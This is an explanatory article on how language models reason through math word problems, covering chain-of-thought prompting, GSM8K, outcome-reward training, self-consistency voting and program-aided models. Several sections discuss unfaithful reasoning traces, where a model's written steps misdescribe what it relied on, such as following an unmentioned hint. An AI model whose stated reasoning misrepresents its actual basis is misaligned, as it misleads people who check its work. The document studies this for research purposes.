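# Plausible and verified reasoning in language models: chain-of-thought prompting, tool use and proof checking

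## Four questions to ask of a written solution

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a mathematics problem, a current model usually writes out intermediate steps before answering. This intermediate text is called the reasoning trace, or trace. The model may also pass part of the work to another program, such as a calculator, a Python interpreter or a proof checker (a program that accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows its rules).

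A trace is *plausible* when it reads as correct to a person or a model that has not checked it. Language models usually meet this low bar because they favour continuations that are common in their training data, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains. A wrong solution can meet it too, since a solution with one wrong sign looks almost exactly like a correct one. A solution is *verified* when it has passed a check outside the text itself. Checks differ in what they cover, so calling a solution verified means little without naming the check.

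### How a model writes out its steps

A model produces text in tokens, which are words, fragments of words or symbols. At each step it processes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a stop token. Two runs on the same prompt can therefore give different outputs, and nothing in the procedure guarantees a correct one, as *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) notes.

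Each new token depends on the text so far, so an early word can change a later one. The textbook chapter *Transformers and Large Language Models* gives the example of a model asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Once the model has produced "Charles", the most probable next token may well be "Darwin". Similarly, if a trace contains "132 loaves", the model can use the 132 when computing any later token.

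Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, explain why writing out steps can help. A single pass through the network performs a limited amount of computation, however hard the problem is. Written steps let the model record a partial result and continue from it, so a harder problem can get more steps. They cite a theoretical result for an idealized version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. If it may write t(n) tokens on an input of length n, it can simulate any computation that takes a Turing machine t(n) steps. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found that their model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of a set of school math problems when it wrote a full solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give the answer alone.

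A model doesn't have to use the solution it has written. The question is still in the text, so the model can answer directly from that.

The prompt is the text the model starts from. It may contain only a question, or it may begin with worked examples. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to join a few questions and their answers, add the new question at the end, and let the model continue the pattern. This doesn't change the model's parameters. In chain-of-thought prompting, which raised accuracy on many tasks, each example is a triple ⟨x, t, y⟩ of question, written steps and answer. The model then tends to write its own steps before it answers.

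### The bakery problem

The first figure in the paper by Gao and colleagues shows such a prompt. In the worked example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The steps are that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, and that 5 + 6 = 11. The new question is how many loaves a bakery has left if it bakes 200, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store.

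The model's trace first adds up the sales:

93 + 39 = 132

It then subtracts the sales and the returned loaves from the 200:

200 − 132 − 6 = 62

Both calculations are correct, but the answer, 62, is wrong. The returned loaves come back to the bakery, so the last line should read 200 − 132 + 6 = 74. The trace would make sense if the bakery had given 6 loaves away, and a reader who skims the word "returned" can easily miss the error.

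This is a *formulation error*, meaning that the model turned the problem into the wrong equation. In an *execution error*, the model has the right equation but carries it out incorrectly, for example by writing 200 − 132 + 6 = 84 instead of 74. Gao and colleagues cite a similar division from earlier work, in which the two most common failures of a model with extra training on mathematical text were "incorrect reasoning" and "incorrect calculation".

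A calculator catches only execution errors. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator that works as follows. The model marks a calculation with special brackets, and a program evaluates the expression and overwrites whatever the model would have put after the equals sign. Given 200 − 132 − 6, the program returns 62, but it cannot check whether that expression fits the problem about the loaves and the grocery store.

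The same figure shows the faulty trace beside a solution in which the model writes a short Python program and the computer runs it. In the published conference version, Gao and colleagues print the full program, which subtracts both sales, adds the returned loaves and outputs 74. The answers differ because the model wrote a different equation in each solution. Python only evaluated the second equation, and would have printed 62 without raising an error if the model had put a minus sign before the returned loaves.

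### Right, valid, faithful, verified

One can ask four separate questions about the bakery trace, or about any other written solution:

- Is the final answer right? The share of problems with a right answer, whatever the steps, is the *final-answer accuracy*.
- Is every step right? A trace is *valid* if each step is correct and follows from what came before.
- Did the model rely on these steps? A trace is *faithful* if it reflects what the model actually relied on to reach its answer.
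- Which outside check has the solution passed, and what does that check cover? The answer says in what sense the solution is verified.

For the bakery trace, the first two answers are no. The third is unknown, since the printed text is compatible with either answer. On the fourth, the trace would pass a calculator check on both lines but fail a comparison with the correct answer, 74. That comparison would not locate the mistake, but a person who checked each line against the wording of the problem would find it in the last one.

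The first three properties can come apart in almost every combination. The cases below are invented, and all use the bakery problem.

| What happens | Answer | Valid? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes 93 + 39 = 132 and 200 − 132 + 6 = 74, and takes its answer from the last line | 74, right | yes | yes |
| It writes the same lines, but it memorized the answer in training and would give 74 whatever they contained | 74, right | yes | no |
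| It writes 93 + 39 = 120 and 200 − 120 − 6 = 74, and takes its answer from the last line | 74, right | no | yes |
| It writes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62 and takes its answer from that line | 62, wrong | no | yes |
| It writes the correct lines, then answers 80 because a remark in the prompt suggested 80 | 80, wrong | yes | no |
| It writes the line ending in 62, then gives the memorized answer | 74, right | no | no |

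In the third case, an execution error and a formulation error cancel out. The sum is 12 too low, which makes the answer 12 too high, but subtracting 6 loaves instead of adding them lowers it by 12. Real solutions can also reach the right answer by luck. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model to score solutions, labelling its training examples by final answer alone, and they acknowledge that some of the solutions labelled correct used flawed reasoning.

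A trace that is both valid and faithful is unlikely to give a wrong answer, except through a slip in copying out the last number, but neither property is enough alone. The fifth case also depends on whether the trace includes the final answer. Nwadike and colleagues require the steps of a valid trace to agree with the final conclusion as well as with one another, so the case would fail their definition. Here, validity concerns only the steps before the answer, which keeps it separate from whether the answer is right.

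Validity and faithfulness call for different kinds of evidence. Anyone can test the bakery trace for validity by working through the problem by hand. Where mechanical checks exist, such as recomputing the arithmetic or running a proof checker, Nwadike and colleagues recommend them over judging whether the steps look sensible. Faithfulness can't be checked directly because, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out, nobody has a true record of the model's reasoning to compare an explanation with. An explanation can therefore convince people and still misdescribe what the model did.

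Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, break the question into parts. Write P for the prompt, C for the trace (their "chain of thought") and A for the answer. In a faithful solution, information relevant to the answer travels along the path P → C → A. In an unfaithful one it can take a shortcut, P → A. Their account sets three requirements:

- Sufficiency: the trace settles the answer, so that the remaining uncertainty H(A | C) is low.
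- Completeness: once one knows the trace, the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

A trace can meet one requirement and fail another. If a model uses every line it wrote but also follows a hint that it never mentions, the trace is necessary but incomplete. Establishing necessity requires an experiment, because reading the trace is not enough. In the bakery trace, one could replace 132 with 142 in the first line and let the model continue. An answer of 52 would suggest that the model relies on that line. If it still answered 62, the number probably came from somewhere else. Even an answer of 52 would not rule out an additional influence from outside the trace.

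### GSM8K

The bakery question is typical of GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. They hired people to write the problems and explain the solutions in ordinary language. Each problem takes 2 to 8 steps, almost all of them addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve every one. Each answer is a single number, and it is a whole number in all the examples they print.

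Scoring only the final answer is easy to automate. *Language Models Can Manufacture and Scale Looped Transformers via Weight Rewriting* (2026) describes a typical procedure, used on a test set of 1,319 problems. The procedure ignores everything in the model's output before the last number, strips commas, dollar signs and a trailing period from that number, and compares it with the reference answer.

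The reference answers are not perfect either. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that less than 2% of the problems contain serious errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) put the share of flawed problems at about 5%. One flawed problem begins with ten cattle stalls and later distributes new cows among "the twenty stalls". A cleaned-up revision of the test set keeps only 1,209 problems. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that, on one ambiguous problem, 107 of 134 models gave the answer that fits the more natural reading of the English. The reference answer follows the other reading, so a scoring program marks all 107 as wrong.

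By early 2025 the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, so it is no longer a hard test. It is useful here because a reader can check any solution by hand in a minute.

### Training on checked answers

An automatic answer check can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training procedure makes the rewarded ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* for the version in which a checking program sets the reward. For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

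v(x, y) = α if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as checking the destination and skipping the path. Much of the method's appeal is that no one has to demonstrate a good solution, and it has become a standard part of training reasoning models, which write a long trace before they answer. The trace itself is usually not graded. A model that writes 93 + 39 = 120 and then subtracts the returned loaves earns the full reward, while one that sets up the right equation but gets the last addition wrong earns nothing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model may also earn nothing if it solves the problem but formats the answer in an unexpected way.

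The alternative is to grade the steps as well. *VeriGate* (2026) explains that developers hesitate to do this because the usual graders of steps are trained models with biases that a model in training can learn to exploit, whereas a check on the final answer is hard to fool if the checker is sound. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), recent studies of the method reward the final answer almost exclusively.

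Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested how training on outcome rewards affects the reasoning trace. They trained small models on 40 automatically scored tasks and took two measurements before and after training. The first measured whether a model used its trace. They cut the trace off after each token, forced an early answer, and compared the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point with its probability after the full trace. If the two probabilities were close, the rest of the trace made little difference. The second measured whether the trace contained enough information to determine the answer. They deleted the answer from the trace and asked a second model to work it out, once with the question and once without it. The trace passed if both attempts gave the same answer.

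Training improved accuracy, but in the main experiment, with a 3-billion-parameter model, reliance on the trace fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix task, the traces shrank to vague plans while the answers improved. Where both measures ended up low, the researchers could train the model to answer without a trace and get similar accuracy, so the written steps had contributed little. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy increased by more than 50 points.

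The largest model in these experiments had 7 billion parameters, and many of the tasks could be solved without written steps, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a large reasoning model ignores its trace on a hard problem. They do show that we can't assume a trace helped just because accuracy rose while the model was writing it. When Yu and colleagues added a reward for the two measures, both improved and accuracy held up. The problem therefore seems to come more from what the reward leaves out than from reinforcement learning itself.

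## Chain-of-thought prompting on grade-school word problems

In 2021 and 2022, researchers got models to write steps by showing them worked examples, either as training data or in the prompt. Training models on rewards to do this came later.

### Scratchpads

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write intermediate results in text they called a scratchpad. For 29 + 57, the training text does long addition from the right: 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries 0, so the sum is 86. The models had between 2 million and 1 billion parameters and trained on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 8 digits. Above a certain size they learned to add this way, and the larger ones also did better on numbers with 9 or 10 digits, which were not in the training data. Models trained without the intermediate steps failed completely on these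 longer numbers.

In another experiment, a model with 137 billion parameters had to predict the output of short Python programs. It wrote a trace listing each line the computer would execute, followed by the values of the variables at that point. The researchers could check every trace mechanically by running the program. After training on a small set of programs, the model gave the right output for 24.6% of the test examples, but only 6.7% of its traces matched the real execution. A fully matching trace ends in the right output, so nearly three-quarters of the right outputs followed a trace with an error. With far more training data, the two figures rose to 46.0% and 41.9%, so about one in eleven right outputs had a faulty trace.

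*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a scratchpad stores earlier results for later steps but does not check that each step follows from the one before. In the Python experiment, the record of the program's real execution provided that check, but word problems have no such record.

### Eight worked examples

In *Chain of Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to write steps in ordinary language without further training. They called the steps between each example's input and output a chain of thought rather than a "solution" because solutions and explanations typically come after the answer, and these steps come before it.

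"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) uses the same eight handwritten examples for nearly all its sets of word problems, including GSM8K. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The chain of thought gives 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39, then ends with "The answer is 39." None of the eight examples needs more than two operations, though GSM8K problems take up to eight steps. For comparison, the researchers also prompted the models with the same eight questions and only their answers, which they called standard prompting.

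The table shows final-answer accuracy on GSM8K for some of the models tested. PaLM, LaMDA and UL2 are from Google, and GPT-3 and Codex are from OpenAI.

| Model | Parameters | Standard prompting | Chain-of-thought prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| Codex | not given | 19.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
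| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Chain-of-thought prompting roughly tripled the score of the largest PaLM model. It lowered accuracy in the smallest models, because they wrote what Wei and colleagues call "fluent but illogical chains of thought". These chains were plausible but invalid, and a reader judging only by style would have had trouble telling them from a better model's output.

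The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with either prompt on questions that need a single operation, but chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7% on a set of problems with several steps. The exact wording of the examples mattered less. When two other members of the team wrote their own steps for the same eight questions, LaMDA 137B scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K, and it scored 11.1% with a deliberately terse version. All three scores beat the 6.5% from standard prompting.

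All of these scores are far below those of the leading models of 2026, for which GSM8K is no longer a hard test.

### Why the steps help

To find out where the gain came from, Wei and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method. They used only LaMDA 137B because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive. For comparison, LaMDA 137B solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems with standard prompting and 14.3% with chain-of-thought prompting.

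**Equation only.** When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, accuracy was 5.4%, so the equation alone does not explain the benefit. It did help on easier sets of problems, which suggests that the words matter most when it takes many steps to get from the question to the equation. According to an analysis in the paper's first version, LaMDA correctly evaluated 83% of expressions with one operation, but only 36% of those with two and 9.5% of those with three, so splitting a calculation into single operations makes it more reliable. But chain-of-thought prompting still did better on GSM8K when a Python program did the arithmetic for both versions, so the written steps must also have reduced formulation errors.

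In the dots-only condition, the model wrote one dot for each character in the equation, then gave the answer. The dots allowed extra computation but added no content. Accuracy was 6.4%, so additional computation alone does not explain the gain from chain-of-thought prompting in this setup. The row of dots was shorter than a full chain of thought, and LaMDA had not been trained to use it, so the result does not carry over to models trained with meaningless intermediate tokens.

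**Reasoning after the answer.** The examples gave the answer first and the steps second, so the steps could not affect the answer. If the steps in the examples helped only by making the model recall relevant knowledge, their position should not matter. Accuracy was 6.1%, which means the whole gain from chain-of-thought prompting disappeared.

The last ablation is relevant to faithfulness because it shows that, across many problems, the extra right answers depended on the model writing steps first. It does not show that any particular answer came from the steps above it. The gap between 6% and 14% is also small and comes from a weak model, though it is many times larger than the variation of about 0.4 points that the researchers saw when they shuffled the examples.

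Wei and colleagues write that a chain of thought provides "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model", which suggests how the model might have reached an answer and where it went wrong. In the same sentence they add that "fully characterizing a model's computations that support an answer remains an open question". People who quote only the first half make this suggestion sound like a claim that the chain of thought faithfully shows how the model reached its answer, which none of the paper's experiments tested.

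### Reading a hundred traces

Validity was easier to study because the researchers could read the traces. They took 50 random GSM8K problems that LaMDA 137B had answered correctly and 50 that it had answered incorrectly.

Of the 50 right answers, all but two came with a correct chain of thought. In one of the two exceptions, 36 penguins are sunbathing, a third go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculates that each group has 12 penguins and then answers 12, without calculating how many are left. The answer is right only because the remaining third is also 12.

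Another case shows how easily a careful reader can miss an error. Guests at a lunch are offered 40 pieces of pie, 14 remain, and the question is how many the guests took. The model writes that they *ate* 14 pieces and that 40 − 14 = 26 were *left*, then answers 26. The arithmetic and the answer are right, but both statements about the pie are false. The paper's first version included this trace among its examples of correct ones. The final version lists it as having "inverted semantics" and credits a reader with finding a mistake in the manual error analysis.

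The count depends on how strict the reader is. The main text of the final version gives two faulty chains, the appendix gives one, and a table in the appendix gives seven imperfect cases. Some of the others contain lines that are false as written, such as 60 − 1/3 = 40 for a third of 60 workers leaving, but the authors judged their logic to be sound. The same 50 traces can therefore give a trace error rate (the share of right answers with at least one wrong step) of anywhere from 2% to 14%. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) lists a rate of 14.0% for PaLM 540B and credits it to earlier work. That rate equals seven in 50, so it may come from this audit of a different model.

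Even with an agreed standard, 50 traces give only a rough estimate. Two faulty traces in 50 are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. This rules out that a third of LaMDA's right answers rested on faulty steps, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 10%. The traces also come only from problems that LaMDA solved, about 190 of the 1,319 in the test set, and these were probably among the easier ones. The rate could be quite different on harder problems or with another model.

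Wei and colleagues point out that it is hard to reach the right answer by coincidence when the answer can be any number. Wrong reasoning has a good chance of reaching the right answer on yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, and they did not audit the reasoning traces for those questions in the same way.

For the 50 wrong answers, they asked what change would make each trace correct:

| Change needed | Share | Example |
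|---|---|---|
| Correct a calculation | 8% | 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, where the product is 600 |
| Correct a number in an equation | 16% | 15 hours a week for 50 weeks becomes 15 × 30, with the hourly pay in place of the weeks |
| Add one missing step | 22% | Two recipes have 20 and 40 instructions, and the model answers 40 without adding them |
| Rewrite most of it | 54% | Of 110 coins, 30 more are gold than silver, and the model takes 110 − 30 = 80 as the number of silver coins |

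The first three groups make up the 46% of traces that were almost correct. The remaining 54% had major errors, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question. Eight of these 27 traces were also incoherent, with statements that did not follow from earlier ones or that contradicted basic facts about the world.

Only the 8% in the first row are pure execution errors. Another 34% of the traces contained a miscalculation along with some other mistake, so a calculator would have fixed the arithmetic, but the final answer would still have been wrong. If the 8% share held for all of LaMDA's wrong answers, a calculator should have raised accuracy by about 7 points. When the researchers added one, accuracy rose by only 3 to 3.5 points. The 8% estimate rests on four traces, so a gap of that size is unsurprising. For PaLM 540B, the calculator raised accuracy only from 56.9% to 58.6%,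 so most of its remaining errors were not slips in arithmetic.

The paper's discussion section acknowledges that there is "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths" and that incorrect paths can lead to right answers as well as wrong ones. It also leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning.

### Wrong steps in the examples

If the examples in a prompt teach a model how to reason, examples with bad reasoning should ruin the effect. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions. They kept the questions and the correct final answers but rewrote the steps so that they no longer led from the question to the answer. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The rewritten steps say that her sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates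 than Leah and that, after they eat 35, "since 10 + 35 = 45", they have 45 − 6 = 39 left, with no explanation for the 6.

On 800 GSM8K problems, the model scored 15.4% when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid steps and 39.5% when the steps were invalid. Valid steps therefore raised the score by 33.1 points and invalid steps by 24.1, or about 73% as much. The paper's abstract gives a higher figure, "over 80-90%", because it compares the total scores, which include the 15.4% that the model reached without any steps.

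Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy far more. When the researchers scrambled the order of the steps, accuracy fell to 23.1%. When they replaced the steps with ones about a different topic and different numbers, it fell to 11.0%, below standard prompting. For example, they paired the question about Leah's chocolates with a calculation about the length of Patricia's hair. In 15 of the 20 traces they inspected from this last setting, the model also brought in unrelated topics.

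So the model copied irrelevance from its examples, but when they contained invalid steps, it still wrote valid ones in almost every case where its final answer was right. Wang, Min and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned to write valid steps in its original training, and that the examples mainly show it what kind of text to produce, namely an ordered sequence of steps about the question. Their results for a model trained directly on such problems also support this, since none of the changes to the examples affected it much.

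The experiment varied the validity of the steps in the prompt, so it gives little evidence about what happens when the model's own trace contains an error. Validity in the prompt did have an effect, and the loss of 9 points with invalid examples was not an accident of sampling. Of the 196 problems that the model solved with only one of the two prompts, it solved 134 with the valid examples and 62 with the invalid ones. Still, the result weakens the idea that a user can control the quality of the reasoning by writing good examples. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) built on the finding by putting valid and invalid steps side by side in each example, on the theory that a model can learn from seeing both.

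### Voting on the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used the differences between a model's repeated attempts at a problem to improve on a single trace. Their method, self-consistency, has three steps:

1. Give the model the usual chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample m complete outputs, each with a trace and an answer aᵢ.
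3. Discard the traces and return the answer that occurs most often, that is, the a for which the number of outputs with aᵢ = a is largest.

PaLM 540B solved 74.4% of GSM8K problems with 40 samples per problem. With a single trace, it solved 56.5% in the new paper's own run and 56.9% in the earlier results from Wei and colleagues.

In one published example, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The question is how far he rode between the stops. The single trace calculates 60 − 20 = 40 and leaves out the last 15 miles. Two of the sampled traces get 25, one by calculating 60 − 20 − 15 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. The method assumes that correct solutions, even when they use different steps, tend to agree on the answer more than incorrect ones do.

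Voting across sampled traces can help even when most of them are wrong. If a model gets the right answer 40% of the time and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer will almost always win the vote when enough traces are sampled. The share of samples that agree also indicates how reliable the answer is, since LaMDA was more accurate on problems where more of its samples agreed.

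The vote works against the right answer when the model gives one wrong answer more often than the right one. In the bakery problem, suppose, with invented numbers, that the model misreads "returned" in 55% of its attempts, subtracts the 6 loaves and answers 62. In 35% it gives the correct answer, 74, and in the rest it makes various other mistakes. A vote over 40 attempts then gives 62 about nine times in ten, and a vote over 400 gives it practically always. More samples make the vote more likely to return the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. With PaLM 540B, the winning answer was still wrong on 25.6% of the GSM8K problems.

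Self-consistency therefore checks whether several outputs of one model agree. It cannot replace an outside check, because all 40 attempts can misread the question in the same way. The model's own probabilities did not help to identify the correct solutions either, because it assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong ones. When the researchers weighted each vote by the output's length-adjusted probability, accuracy was 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes.

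Winning the vote also doesn't show whether the steps in any one trace are valid. The bakery trace in which two errors cancel out counts towards 74 as much as a valid one. In a real example from the paper, taken from a set of yes-or-no questions, PaLM is asked whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States, and correctly answers no in two sampled traces. One trace supports that answer with populations of about 88,000 for Albany, Georgia, and 95,000 for Albany, New York, but the authors note that neither figure is exactly correct.

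## Program-aided language models: the model writes the program and Python runs it

Voting over many traces removes some of a model's random arithmetic errors, but a computer can do the arithmetic without making them. In November 2022, Gao and colleagues posted a method called PAL, short for program-aided language models, that leaves all the calculation to Python.

Shortly afterwards, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) presented nearly the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. They tested it on five sets of math word problems and three sets of finance questions, and reported an average gain of around 12% over chain-of-thought prompting.

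### From the question to the printed answer

PAL works as follows:

1. The prompt starts with a few worked examples, each consisting of a question and a Python program that solves it. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores these three numbers, multiplies two of them to get the money spent, and subtracts the result from 23.
2. The examples leave out the final answers, so each one is a pair ⟨x, t⟩ of question and steps.
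3. The new question comes last, and the model writes a complete program for it.
4. Python runs the program once, and the printed result is the answer. It does not go back to the model.

Gao and colleagues also mention running the program piece by piece and showing the model each result, which is closer to how current models use a code interpreter. PAL's prompt has the model write a program for every question, whereas some later models learn when to call a tool.

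The variables in the examples have meaningful names, such as `num_apples_in_basket`. Comments, which are notes that Python ignores, gave no further benefit on word problems, so Gao and colleagues left them out of those examples.

One of the PAL counting tasks shows how the method divides the work between the model and Python. The question lists a chair, two potatoes, a cauliflower, three fridges and some other things, and asks for the number of vegetables. In the worked example, the program lists the vegetables with their quantities, and Python adds up the quantities. Whoever writes the program decides which items are vegetables. If the model includes a fridge, Python will add it to the total.

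### Small numbers and large numbers

With OpenAI's Codex as the model, PAL solved 72.0% of GSM8K problems. Chain-of-thought prompting solved 65.6% with the same model.

About half of the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so it is a weak test of harder arithmetic. Gao and colleagues therefore made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Accuracy dropped to 23.1% with chain-of-thought prompting and to 61.2% with PAL.

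Large numbers could lower accuracy by making the arithmetic harder or by causing errors in the model's reasoning about the problem. To find out which, the researchers compared the traces that Codex wrote for the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 pairs, the wording was nearly identical, which suggests that the main failure was arithmetic. Putting large numbers into the worked examples raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.8%.

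The count of 16 depends on a generous reading of "identical". In one pair that the paper labels identical, about contact lenses at a 10% discount, the small-number trace leaves out the discount and the large-number trace applies it. In a pair that the paper labels different, a shopper gets $2 off each of three baskets that cost $18. With small numbers the model correctly subtracts 3 × 2, but with a large number elsewhere in the question it subtracts 18 × 2. So large numbers probably caused some formulation errors too, though PAL's much higher score suggests that these were the smaller part of the problem.

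### What the interpreter contributes

PAL differs from chain-of-thought prompting in two ways: the model writes code, and Python does the calculating. Gao and colleagues separated the two by asking Codex to write the program and then state the result without running the code. The table compares this condition with others on GSM8K.

| What the model writes | Calculation by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
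| Only the answer | model | 19.7% |
| Steps in words, then the answer | model | 65.6% |
| Step-by-step program, then the answer | model | 23.2% |
| Program with a single expression | Python | 47.8% |
| Step-by-step program | Python | 72.0% |

When Codex had to state the program's result without the interpreter, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 23.2%, so nearly all of PAL's advantage over a bare answer depends on running the code. A trace in words records intermediate results for later lines to use, but a program contains only names for these quantities until it runs, so Codex had to do the entire calculation at once. The drop therefore does not mean that code is a worse format for reasoning than words.

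Accuracy was 24 points lower when the examples put the whole calculation into one expression. Python evaluates 5 + 2 + 2 as easily in one line as in three, so the extra failures must be almost entirely formulation errors, in which the model writes the wrong expression. As in the equation-only test by Wei and colleagues, writing out steps helps a model set up a problem even when the model does none of the arithmetic.

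Descriptive variable names also help the model keep track of what it is calculating, although Python treats `e = a - d` and `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` alike. When the researchers replaced the names with single letters, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for chain-of-thought prompting in that comparison. Adding comments that explained the letters raised accuracy to 69.0%.

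A calculator alone gives a much smaller gain than PAL. Gao and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which adding a calculator to chain-of-thought prompting raised Codex's GSM8K score by 2.3 points, compared with 6.4 for PAL. A calculator only corrects the results of expressions the model has already filled with numbers. In a program, the model can write each number once and refer to it by name, which leaves fewer chances to copy it wrongly. A program can also count through a list or work out dates.

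The method needs a model that can write code. An early text model, text-davinci-001, scored 26.5% with chain-of-thought prompting and 8.6% with PAL. Its successor, text-davinci-002, scored 46.9% with chain-of-thought prompting and 65.8% with PAL.

Voting narrows the difference between the methods. With 40 samples per question, PAL reached 80.4% and chain-of-thought prompting with Codex reached 78.0%. The difference probably shrinks because voting already removes many random arithmetic errors, leaving fewer for the interpreter to prevent. Neither voting nor the interpreter corrects a misreading of the question that most samples share.

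### Two programs for the bakery

The following program solves the bakery problem correctly:

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold + returned
print(answer)
```

It prints 74. The next program makes the same mistake as the bakery trace and subtracts the returned loaves:

```python
baked = 200
sold = 93 + 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold - returned
print(answer)
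```

It prints 62, also without an error message.

Gao and colleagues conclude that PAL's final answer is "guaranteed to be accurate, given the correctly predicted programmatic steps". This conditional claim holds for both programs. The program that adds the returned loaves has the right steps and gives the right answer, 74, while the guarantee doesn't apply to the program that subtracts them, because its steps are wrong. But the condition requires the model to have translated the question into a program correctly, and running the program does not test that. A successful run shows that the code is legal Python and that Python has evaluated the expressions, so someone still has to compare the code with the question.

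Some systems use error messages to repair programs automatically. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes a system for logic problems that sends any error message back to the model, which revises the code until the program runs or time is up. This loop can fix a missing bracket or an undefined variable, but it would accept the program that prints 62 on the first run, because that program produces no error message.

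A test that stops the program if `answer` is smaller than `baked - sold` would catch the mistake, since 62 is less than 68. But whoever writes the test must know that returned loaves increase the number left, and a model that has just misread "returned" is unlikely to write it.

### Where the GSM-Hard answers came from

Each question needed a new reference answer once its number had been changed. Working out 1,319 answers by hand would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used PAL itself. On 71% of the problems, PAL had already answered the original question correctly. For these, they replaced the old number in its program with the large one and ran the program again. For the rest, they sampled more programs, for up to 100 rounds, until one gave the right original answer. They worked out the remaining 50 answers by hand. About 96% of the reference answers therefore come from PAL's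 own programs.

This procedure assumes that a program is correct if it gives the right answer with the original numbers. Suppose a shopper buys 2 bags of 2 apples each, and a program adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It prints 4, which is right. With 5,000,000 bags it prints 5,000,002, which would become the reference answer instead of 10,000,000. If PAL later wrote the same wrong program for the large-number question, the scoring would count it as correct.

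Gao and colleagues acknowledge the risk. They checked 25 of the programs by hand and found all of them correct, but with a sample that small, the error rate could still be as high as about 14% at the 95% confidence level. Programs found only after many attempts are also more likely to have reached the right number by luck.

The procedure also inherits mistakes from GSM8K. *KisMATH* (2025) reports 11 wrong answers and 9 ambiguous questions among 1,000 problems from the test set. When the original answer is wrong, a correct program fails the comparison, and the procedure keeps sampling for a program that gives the wrong answer.

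Later researchers did find faulty reference answers. *MARIO* (Liao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) discusses a problem about three friends who catch Pokémon. GSM-Hard changes the total from 339 to 780,786. The reference program stores the new total but still calculates the answer as (4 × 339 − 33) / 9, which is 147. The model had written 339 into the program more than once, and the replacement changed only the first instance. With the new total, the equations give 347,012⅓ Pokémon, so the changed question has no sensible answer anyway.

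In another case, Farmer Brown has 3,016,226 chickens and cows with 70 legs in total. The reference answer is 6,032,417 chickens, which requires −3,016,191 cows. ToRA, another model that writes programs, got the sign wrong in its program, which printed −6,032,417. ToRA then dropped the minus sign in its final sentence, so its answer matched the reference. PAL avoids mistakes at this last stage because it takes the printed result directly as its answer.

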